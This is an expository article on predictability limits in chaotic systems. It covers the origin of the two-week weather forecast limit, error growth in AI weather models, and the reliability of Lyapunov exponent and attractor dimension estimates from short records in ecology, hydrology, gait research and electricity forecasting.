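The two-week limit on weather forecasts predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace it to a doubling time of five days, which Jule Charney and colleagues reported in 1966 from an early computer model of the global atmosphere. An error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, growing about sevenfold, so the limit follows from the logarithmic formula if the initial error is about a seventh of the tolerance. Halving the initial error would extend the limit to 19 days, so the calculation gives no reason to treat two weeks as a fixed limit.

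Other estimates from the period differed. The doubling time in Lorenz's 1969 model was two to three days, which would halve the horizon for the same initial error. Joseph Smagorinsky put the limit for ordinary weather systems at three weeks or more. Shen and colleagues also quote Lorenz as reluctant to name a maximum range because his conclusions relied on assumptions he could not rigorously defend.

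Lorenz (1975) reported doubling times of two to four days in the models of that time and noted that they omitted the small scales. Lorenz (1982) explained that unobserved small-scale features limit the accuracy of even a one-day forecast, and that the error then doubles from that level. If the best possible one-day error is an eighth of the tolerance and errors double every 2.5 days, the horizon is 1 + 3 × 2.5 = 8.5 days, however good the initial measurement of the large scales. A forecaster can still use the logarithmic formula from the second day on, but the starting error can't be smaller than the best possible one-day error.

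The main objections to the 1969 derivation concern its physics. The model lacks *baroclinic* processes, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* that the model also combines an equation with an energy spectrum that does not fit it. The equation describes two-dimensional flow, in which energy should fall with wavenumber k (the inverse of scale) as k⁻³, but Lorenz emphasised results for energy that falls as k^(−5/3).

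Whether predictability has a finite limit depends on the slope of the energy spectrum. If energy falls as k^(−p), halving the scale multiplies the turnover time by 2^((p−3)/2). This factor is 0.63 for p = 5/3, so the sum of turnover times over successive halvings converges, but it is 1 for p = 3, so the sum is infinite. Rotunno and Snyder found the same dependence when they generalised Lorenz's model. Two-dimensional flow with a k⁻³ spectrum had unlimited predictability, while a related equation with a k^(−5/3) spectrum had a finite limit.

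The real atmosphere has both spectra, roughly k⁻³ for motions larger than about 400 km and k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. Reworking the first table with a ratio of 1 down to 500 km and 0.63 below gives a horizon of 22.8 days instead of 10.8. The horizon is still finite, but its length depends heavily on where the spectrum changes. In a thesis, Leung found that the k⁻³ range also damps the fast growth of errors in somewhat smaller motions, so this growth may appear only in global models that resolve a few kilometres.

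*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) raises a more radical objection. In its simulations of two-dimensional flow, interactions among many small motions made the large ones more predictable, the opposite of what Lorenz proposed. But Lorenz's condition fails in two-dimensional flow, so this result can't settle what happens where the k^(−5/3) range matters.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that substantial initial errors in the large motions may ruin a forecast before errors in the small motions have time to spread to larger scales. In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. Lorenz's limit could therefore be real but not be what limits today's forecasts.

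*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists several later simulations that gave somewhat longer limits than two weeks. A 2019 study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In models detailed enough to simulate individual storm clouds, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Ensemble averages, which cancel some of the random error, had skill for up to about 23 days.

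These numbers differ partly because they apply to different kinds of forecast. A forecast that next month will be warmer than usual has a different horizon from a forecast of rain on a particular afternoon. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and notes that forecasts can have skill beyond two weeks at suitably chosen scales.

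### AI models without the fast growth

Most AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. They take the present state of the atmosphere, predict the state 6 to 24 hours later, then repeat the step on their own output. They now forecast better than the best physics-based models on many common measures.

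In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested how the AI weather model Pangu-Weather responds to tiny changes in its starting state. In a physics-based model, such changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the smallest grow fastest. In Pangu-Weather, they doubled about once a day, however small they were. Selz and Craig extended the test to other model designs in 2026 and again found no rapid growth. Several models had seemed to show it, but rounding errors in graphics processors were the cause.

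Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing growth to coarse training data. ERA5 contains no motions smaller than a few tens of kilometres, and a model trained on one state per day gets no data on most of what happens in between. To test this explanation, they used the two-scale version of Lorenz-96, which has eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained identical networks on different parts of the data and measured how quickly tiny errors grew in the slow variables. The table converts the rates to Lyapunov times using their convention of five days per time unit.

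| System | Growth rate per time unit | Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 | 5.5 hours |
| Network given all variables at every step | 26.8 ± 6.5 | 4.5 hours |
| Network given slow variables at every step | 3.05 ± 1.84 | 1.6 days |
| Network given slow variables at every tenth step | 2.81 ± 1.59 | 1.8 days |

Networks trained on only the slow variables learned a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value. They were still chaotic, but errors of all sizes grew at the same rate, as in Lorenz's three-variable system. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors.

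The networks with coarse data also forecast the slow variables better. Their average error after 4.5 days was about a seventh of that of the network with complete data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network can learn the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without simulating the fast ones, and so avoids their rapidly growing errors. Part of the gap may also arise because the network with all 264 variables had a harder function to learn and learned it less well. At the same step length, its errors in the slow variables were already about seven times larger after a single step, before chaos could amplify them.

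A second experiment supports the idea that AI models learn a smoothed system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forecast network was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead. Predicting the past should be practically impossible for the full atmosphere, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. Even in Lorenz's three-variable system, small errors grow 16 times faster when the equations run backwards. Most of the information loss in the atmosphere occurs at small scales, which coarse data leave out.

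Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, tiny differences began to grow rapidly, with the smallest growing fastest, and the time for which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

This result is consistent with the explanation but does not rule out others. The one-hour network needs 24 steps to cover a day, so it adds its own error 24 times as often, and Gross's formula for imperfect models would give a shorter horizon even if the network had learned nothing new about small scales. The network also produced unphysical weather near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its rapid error growth is the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz-96 experiment is stronger evidence because they knew the true exponents and controlled the data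 each network received.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues examined four models that generate ensembles instead of single forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS. They compared 50 forecasts from each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all starting on 26 June 2021. In all four models, the main differences between forecasts shifted towards larger scales over time, as Lorenz's argument requires, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of differences at small scales well.

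The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences that were already at their maximum, so they could not grow. Only NeuralGCM-ENS started well below that level, and its differences did not grow. It is also the coarsest of the four, and its physical component filters out motions smaller than about 500 km, which may explain why. A fairer test would start all four models from much smaller differences and on many dates.

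### Starting states fitted to known weather

Vonich and Hakim asked whether GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, could forecast the weather correctly for weeks from any starting state. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what actually happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted all the numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast to 14 days.

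The adjusted states cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, which reduces the typical error by about 63%. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. When the fit was extended to 32 days for 61 of the starting times, the correlation between forecast and actual weather patterns stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

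Vonich and Hakim reasoned that if the real atmosphere had a two-week limit, no starting state should allow a skillful forecast beyond that limit. They suggested that errors in small motions may affect large motions only weakly, in which case AI models lose little by omitting the small motions.

But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because calculating the starting states required the weather that followed. Such a fit can be misleading, because a precise enough starting state in a chaotic model can encode the outcomes it was fitted to. The logistic map gives a simple example. If you toss a coin 30 times and write "above ½" for heads and "below ½" for tails, some starting value of the map produces exactly that sequence, since each toss halves the range of starting angles that remain possible. Anyone who knows the tosses can find that value and "forecast" all 30, but it doesn't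 help predict the thirty-first.

GraphCast had much less freedom than this. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. The adjustments were also no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. Some were therefore probably real corrections. However, adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from details specific to each date, which a forecaster could not know.

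Vonich and Hakim also started Pangu-Weather from the states they had adjusted to fit GraphCast. The largest reduction in its error was 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time. A better estimate of the atmosphere should help any good model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

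Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), supports this reading. This time they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 dates. Forecasts improved about as much as before. Changing as few as 1,536 parameters, or 0.004% of the model's total, cut the ten-day error by 71%. A good fit to known weather therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

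They then adjusted both together, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 79% and 14% without this check. The accepted changes are more likely to be real corrections because they help the two models more equally. They still depend on hindsight, because the check used the known outcome.

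Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. To demonstrate a longer limit convincingly, researchers would have to choose the starting state using only observations available at the time, then forecast weather that had not yet happened.

### What a coarse record can measure

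An analyst with a short record has a similar problem to the network given only the slow variables. Daily averages, or readings from one station every few hours, leave out most of the fast motion, and the separations that Rosenstein's method tracks are already large. The slope of its curve is then closer to a finite-size exponent for the range of separations fitted than to the system's true largest exponent.

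That can be an advantage, because a forecaster who starts with errors of that size needs this rate. But extrapolating it to smaller errors is a mistake. In the turbulence example, an analyst who measured growth only between half the tolerance and the full tolerance would get a rate of 0.092 per day. By the logarithmic formula, measuring ten times more accurately would then add 25 days to the horizon, but the true gain is 2.5 days.

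With enough data, the analyst can check for this problem by fitting separate slopes to pairs that start close together and pairs that start further apart, for instance by varying ε in Kantz's method. In a system with a single scale, the slopes agree. If the closer pairs separate faster, the growth rate may depend on the size of the error, although random shocks and the initial jump in the curve can have the same effect. Measurement noise can hide the difference by making the closer pairs appear to separate more slowly.

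A short record seldom contains enough close pairs for this comparison, but the analyst can always average the readings over longer and longer intervals. If the estimated exponent keeps falling as the intervals lengthen, its value at the original resolution probably depends on the sampling too. The analyst should then report the sampling interval and any averaging along with the exponent, and quote horizons only for starting errors and tolerances within the range of separations used in the fit.

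## What the diagnostics have found in real short records

Researchers have applied these methods to populations, rivers, walking and electricity for decades, with very uneven results. The table shows the data they usually have.

| Field | Typical record | Usual method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 30 to 200 yearly or monthly counts | Exponent from a fitted model | Few readings and frequent random shocks |
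| Hydrology | One to several thousand readings of rainfall or river flow | Attractor dimension | Zeros, skewed values and strong autocorrelation |
| Human walking | Four or five minutes of motion at 100 readings a second | Rosenstein's method | A few hundred strides, each with random variation |
| Electricity | Years of daily or hourly load, or wind readings | Wolf's or Rosenstein's method | Weather drives the series from outside the record |

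### Animal and plant populations

The first ecological surveys found almost no chaos. Ellner describes in *Chaos Meets Data in Population Ecology* how ecologists fitted each record with an equation that predicts next year's population from this year's alone, then checked whether it was chaotic. In 1976 Hassell, Lawton and May did this for 28 insect populations. Most had a stable equilibrium, and the only chaotic one was a laboratory colony of blowflies. A later survey classed one of 634 series as chaotic. The approach assumes that no predator, competitor or food supply responds to the population being counted.

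Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) dropped that assumption in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*. Before looking at real populations, they measured how often six detectors misclassified short, noisy series from 37 simulated models, some chaotic and others periodic or random.

| Detector | Chaotic series missed | Other series called chaotic | Real populations called chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
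| Jacobian exponent | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |
| Rosenstein's method | 8% | 66% | not applied |
| Horizontal visibility graph | 62% | 10% | not applied |
| Chaos decision tree | 73% | 2% | not applied |

The Jacobian method fits a linear model around each state and multiplies the derivatives, much as LENNS does with a neural network. Recurrence quantification measures patterns in a recurrence plot, and the visibility graph links readings that have only lower readings between them. The decision tree screens out random data before applying the 0–1 test.

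The Jacobian method flags 71% of chaotic series and 4% of non-chaotic ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of chaos by 18. Rosenstein's method flags 92% of chaotic series and 66% of non-chaotic ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.4. Its false positive rate is high because random shocks push neighbouring trajectories apart whether or not the population is chaotic, as Ellner and colleagues had warned thirty years earlier.

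Rogers and colleagues then applied the three best detectors to the Global Population Dynamics Database. They kept 172 of its 4,471 series, each with at least 30 readings and no major gaps. The Jacobian method classed 34% of these as chaotic, or 30% after they reclassified six series with strong trends or nearly linear behaviour. The least predictable series were not the ones most often classed as chaotic, which suggests that noise was not producing the positive results.

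Correcting the 34% for both kinds of error gives (0.34 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or 45%. This correction works only if real populations resemble the simulated ones. If the true rate of false alarms were 20% instead of 4%, the corrected figure would be 27%.

The older surveys found less chaos mainly because they used a single lag. When Rogers and colleagues restricted the Jacobian method to one lagged value, the share of series it classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 10%. With the older surveys' equations, the share fell to 6% or less. A 1995 survey with more flexible methods found chaos in 11% of its series, but it covered only 27 series, according to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought*.

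Chaos is also harder to detect in short records. When Rogers and colleagues cut the chaotic series to their last 30 readings, 42% were no longer classified as chaotic. Chaos was detected more often in longer records, in 58% of the 57 series with at least 70 readings. Plankton probably account for part of that increase, because the share was 40% in a group of 30 of these series that included no plankton.

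Plankton tested positive for chaos by far the most often, in 81% of phytoplankton and 77% of zooplankton series, compared with 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. But 33 of the 34 plankton series came from one place, so they may partly record the same fluctuations. When Rogers and colleagues counted each of the 57 locations once, by its median exponent, only 21% of locations were chaotic. They also tested 34 zooplankton series from three lakes not in the database, and 47% were chaotic.

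Among the chaotic populations, the exponent falls with body mass M roughly as M^(−1/6), so a million-fold increase in mass makes the Lyapunov time ten times longer. Sampling may explain some of this pattern, because most bird and mammal series are yearly and most plankton series are monthly. For the same exponent per reading, the exponent per month is twelve times smaller in a yearly series than in a monthly one. However, laboratory populations show a similar slope.

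The ecologist Aaron King told Quanta Magazine (2022) that Rogers and Munch had looked for chaos "in a more sensible way". *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* adopts the Jacobian method for its own experiments but uses only the sign of the exponent, because a precise value requires 10,000 readings or more. *Survival and weak chaos* describes Lyapunov exponents as no longer a gold standard for analysing time series. The strongest evidence for chaos in populations may come from the laboratory. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* cites insect populations that changed from stable to periodic to irregular as experimenters changed the conditions, which is much harder to explain as noise.

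"Chaotic" also has a broad meaning in the 2022 survey. The Jacobian method estimates the exponent with random shocks included, and the shocks can make the exponent positive even if the population would be stable without them. The survey is therefore good evidence that many populations amplify small disturbances, but weaker evidence that their fluctuations would continue without the shocks.

### Rainfall and river flow

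From the late 1980s, a growing number of hydrologists reported that rainfall, river flow and lake storage had attractors with dimensions between about ½ and 10. In *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, Koutsoyiannis (2006) argued that ordinary features of hydrological data can produce such results without chaos.

Most of the claims relied on the *correlation dimension*, the exponent D for which the share of pairs of delay vectors less than h apart is proportional to h^D when h is small. As the embedding dimension m grows, D should level off for a deterministic system and keep rising for random data.

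Records with many zeros can give a misleadingly low D. In a daily rainfall record from Vakari in western Greece, 60% of the 11,476 values are zero. The distance between any two dry days is 0, so with m = 1 the share of close pairs never falls below 36%, however small h is, and D is zero. Longer vectors have the same problem because many consist entirely of zeros. An analyst who ignores the smallest distances and measures D at 1–10% of the range still gets a value below 1.5, even with m = 8, which can be mistaken for a sign of a low-dimensional attractor.

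Skewed values have a similar effect. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of a value below y is y^(1/8), so most values are tiny and a few are large. Two values are within h of each other mainly when both are below h, which has probability h^(1/8) × h^(1/8) = h^(1/4). Each reading in the vector therefore adds only ¼ to the dimension, and independent random numbers with m = 8 have a dimension of 2 instead of 8.

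Autocorrelation makes this worse. Koutsoyiannis generated 10,000 skewed random values with a correlation of 0.72 between neighbours, and the estimated dimension levelled off at about 1. After he removed every vector that contained a very small value, the estimates at m = 1 and m = 2 equalled the embedding dimension m, as they should for random data.

The records were also far too short for the embeddings in use. One published rule requires about 10^(2 + 0.4m) readings for embedding dimension m, which is 10,000 for m = 5 and a million for m = 10. Some hydrologists used m = 40, which would require 10^18. Koutsoyiannis calculated that strongly skewed data can require more readings than this rule gives. In one example, m = 2 required 252,000.

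Koutsoyiannis also gave an argument against chaos in rainfall that doesn't require estimating a dimension. The longest dry spell in a 132-year record from Athens lasted 130 days. With a delay of ten days, a vector of 13 readings spans 121 days, so it contains only zeros on ten successive days of that spell. If a deterministic rule turns an all-zero vector into another all-zero vector once, it must do so every time, and it would never rain again. The vector therefore needs at least 14 readings, and the embedding theorem then implies an attractor dimension above 6. For rainfall in continuous time, he concluded that no finite dimension is enough.

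This argument would rule out any finite dimension even for a system with only one variable. Suppose someone records the logistic map as 0 whenever x is below 0.9, and as x − 0.9 otherwise. About 80% of the record is zeros, and the runs of zeros can be arbitrarily long. The embedding theorem assumes a smooth measurement that distinguishes states through their histories, but a rain gauge reads 0 for many different states of the atmosphere, often for weeks. Long dry spells therefore show that delay vectors of daily rainfall can't identify the atmosphere's state, whatever its true dimension. This is still enough to discredit a low-dimensional attractor reconstructed from such a record.

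Koutsoyiannis found no sign of chaos in his own records, but most of them could not have shown it. The best was a series of 18,888 hourly humidity readings from Athens, which has no zeros and little skew. Its estimated dimension equalled the embedding dimension m for every m up to 4, as it would for random data, so an attractor with a dimension much below 4 is unlikely. For daily flow in the Pinios River and 1,586 months of rainfall in Athens, only the estimate at m = 1 was reliable, and both random data and almost any chaotic attractor would give a dimension of 1 there.

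Koutsoyiannis and two colleagues used a chaos-based method to forecast the monthly flow of the Nile, but it worked equally well on artificial flows from a random model, so the good forecasts did not settle whether the river is chaotic. In 2002, Schertzer and colleagues had already challenged one claim of chaos in rainfall and runoff, which Sivakumar and colleagues had defended. Rivers may still be chaotic, but Koutsoyiannis's results with random series remove most of the support for the very low dimensions that earlier studies reported.

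### Human walking

Gait researchers use Rosenstein's method to measure how steadily a person walks. In *Gait Stability and Its Influencing Factors in Older Adults*, people walked up and down a 25-metre track for four minutes with motion sensors on the foot and upper back. At 100 readings a second, this gives 24,000 readings but only about 220 strides.

*The Effects of Rhythmic Sensory Cues on the Temporal Dynamics* describes a typical analysis, which takes the delay from the autocorrelation and the embedding dimension m from the false-neighbour test. Researchers usually fit two slopes to Rosenstein's curve. According to *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals*, the short-term exponent covers the first stride and the long-term exponent covers strides four to ten. *Sensor-Based Fall Risk Assessment* treats a higher exponent as a sign of a less stable gait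 and a greater risk of falling.

The number of strides affects the estimated short-term exponent even if the person walks in exactly the same way. Suppose the differences between strides are purely random and vary in D independent directions. The distance from a stride to its nearest neighbour among n strides then shrinks like n^(−1/D). One stride later, the two strides are as far apart as any unrelated pair, regardless of n, so the exponent is positive even though the variation is random rather than chaotic. Going from 100 strides to 200 raises the exponent by (ln 2)/D, which is 0.14 per stride for D = 5 and 0.23 for D = 3.

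The embedding matters for the same reason, because adding coordinates makes close matches rarer, which increases the starting distance and lowers the slope. Researchers also build the state in different ways, often from position, velocity and acceleration instead of lagged values. Exponents are therefore comparable only between people with the same number of strides and the same embedding. Turns are another problem on a short track. A walker crosses 25 metres in about 20 strides, so if each pair must be followed for ten strides, it can start only in the first half of a crossing, unless the analyst includes the turns.

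The evidence on falls is suggestive but limited. Amirpourabasi, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Measures of Walking in Healthy Older Adults*, reviewed attempts to use people's movements to identify who is at risk of falling, and noted that researchers use a range of nonlinear measures. *Walking Stability and Risk of Falls* found that healthy older adults with higher Lyapunov exponents for some components of leg movement did worse on two tests of physical function, which measure balance and mobility rather than falls. The correlations were small to moderate, and a correlation of 0.3, for example, leaves 91% of the variation in test scores unexplained.

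Walking speed may explain part of such correlations. In *Changes in Walking Stability at Different Percentages of Preferred Walking Speed*, the exponent for sideways sway in the middle of a step fell as people sped up from 70% to 100% of their preferred speed. Someone who walks slowly out of caution could have a higher exponent from speed alone. A better test is to record people first and count their falls afterwards. *Functional differences between lower limbs during gait in relation to fall risk* does this with 131 people aged 60 or over, who each walked for five minutes.

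Even if the exponent predicts falls, it does not give a forecast horizon. Researchers attribute the separation between strides to noise in the nerves, muscles or surroundings. The short-term exponent comes from the start of the curve, where even random data produce a jump. The separation then levels off at the normal difference between two strides, which is small compared with the movement of the leg. Apart from a slow drift in timing, the leg's position is therefore almost as predictable ten strides ahead as two. A fall usually starts with a large disturbance, such as a trip, and the growth of small differences may be a poor guide to how well a person recovers from one.

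### Electricity load and wind power

*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (Almomani and Ajjarapu, 2026) reviews more than 165 publications, 42 of them on forecasting. Most of the forecasting papers estimate an exponent from a series of load, wind, solar output or prices, and use a positive value to justify a predictor based on delay vectors. A positive value is unnecessary, because Guegan and Leroux conclude that an exponent of zero "plays no role whatsoever" as a dividing line in forecasting deterministic systems. A forecaster can test the predictor on held-out data instead.

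Only one of the 42 papers used the exponent to calculate a limit on forecasts. Mohamed, Jaïdane-Saïdane and colleagues (2007), in *Variability of Predictability of the Daily Peak Load Using Lyapunov Exponent Approach*, studied daily peak load in Tunisia. They took differences between successive days and between days a week apart, then applied Kantz's method with m = 5 and a delay of four days. For 1996–2004, they got an exponent of about 0.032.

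Almomani and Ajjarapu convert the exponent of 0.032 to a horizon of about three days, the time for an error to grow by a factor of e. If the exponent is per day, their formula gives 1/0.032, or 31 days, and the error would grow by only 10% in three days. Their table gives exponents from 0.020 to 0.041, which correspond to horizons of 50 to 24 days.

Whichever figure is right, it applies to the differenced series. Differencing removes the trend and the weekly cycle, which are the easiest parts of the load to forecast. The two rounds used here also quadruple the variance of any independent noise. Ould Mohamed Mahmoud, Mhamdi and Jaïdane-Saïdane later split Tunisian peak load into oscillations of different lengths to find the part suitable for long-term forecasts. That part can stay predictable much longer than the day-to-day changes.

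The exponent rose after 2000, as more Tunisians installed air conditioning. Almomani and Ajjarapu take this as proof that electricity load became less predictable, while Mohamed and colleagues write only that their results "may explain" the worse forecasts. A load that depends more on the weather is subject to larger random shocks, which can raise an exponent estimated from neighbouring points even if the load is not chaotic.

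The results for wind and solar power are harder to interpret. The exponents for wind power and wind speed are mostly between 0.05 and 0.25, but the survey lists them without units of time, so an exponent of 0.16 could mean a Lyapunov time of about one hour if it is per ten-minute reading or six hours if it is per hourly reading. One group reported an exponent of 0.0000934 for a rooftop solar installation. If that is per ten-minute reading, the Lyapunov time is 74 days, although a passing cloud can change the output within minutes. Almomani and Ajjarapu suspect that the estimate reflects the daily cycle of sunlight or a numerical artefact.

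Despite these problems, they call the horizon formula a "rigorous upper bound" on how far ahead any predictor can be accurate. The formula does not support this, because the horizon also depends on the initial error, which a better model or better data can reduce, as the Lorenz system forecasts showed.

A forecaster can also use information that isn't in the load record. Suppose that at some lead time, past load no longer helps predict future load, temperature accounts for 80% of the variance in load, and a weather forecast captures 81% of the variance in temperature. A model that uses the weather forecast leaves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19, or 35%, of the variance in load unexplained. Its typical error is 59% of the standard deviation of load, compared with a full standard deviation for a model that uses only past load.

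Even if the weather and the power grid form one larger system with its own exponent, an exponent estimated from daily peak load can't establish the bound, because it gives neither the right starting error nor the right growth rates. Weather observations describe the state of that system much more precisely than past load does, and errors in the atmosphere grow at different rates depending on their size. Almomani and Ajjarapu themselves list the omission of temperature, sunlight and prices as an open problem.

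The calculated horizon is also uncertain. Measurement noise can make it too long and random shocks can make it too short, so it can't serve as a bound.

For electricity prices in New England, exponents of 0.027 to 0.032 per hour gave horizons of 12 to 20 hours. Errors grow by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9 over that time, so the initial error must already be more than half of the tolerated error. The horizon therefore depends at least as much on the poor starting accuracy as on chaos. *Application of deep learning and chaos theory for load forecasting in Greece* uses the exponent to set how far ahead its neural networks forecast, with predictions for 10 and 20 days. To test whether a calculated horizon is a real limit, researchers would have to continue the forecasts beyond it and include a model that uses weather forecasts.

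### Why some findings held up better

The hydrological records were often ten to a hundred times longer than the ecological ones, yet they produced some of the least reliable claims, so record length does not explain the difference. The ecological survey's greatest advantage was that Rogers and colleagues tested their detectors on series they knew were not chaotic before trusting any positive result. Koutsoyiannis ran the same check in hydrology only after nearly two decades of claims, and the standard method failed it.

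Almomani and Ajjarapu found that only one of the 42 electricity forecasting papers used surrogate data and that none reported a negative exponent, which they call "suspicious". In the ecological simulations, Rosenstein's method gave a positive result for two thirds of the non-chaotic series. The false positive rate may be different for electricity records, which are usually longer, but if every series tests positive, there is no evidence that the tests can detect the absence of chaos.

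The more reliable findings are also more limited. Rogers and colleagues rely mainly on the sign of the exponent, which a short record can sometimes determine, and they checked their result on lakes outside the original database. Gait researchers can compare two groups of walkers without knowing the true exponent, as long as speed, number of strides and embedding are the same. Claiming that rainfall has a dimension of 1.5 or that electricity load has a forecast horizon of three days requires an accurate estimate, and errors that would leave the exponent's sign unchanged can make the estimate useless.

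The stricter approach would suit electricity well, because utilities have long records and score their forecasts every day. An analyst could run a surrogate test with random load series that keep the trend and weekly cycle as well as the autocorrelation, then compare forecasts with and without weather data at lead times shorter and longer than the calculated horizon.
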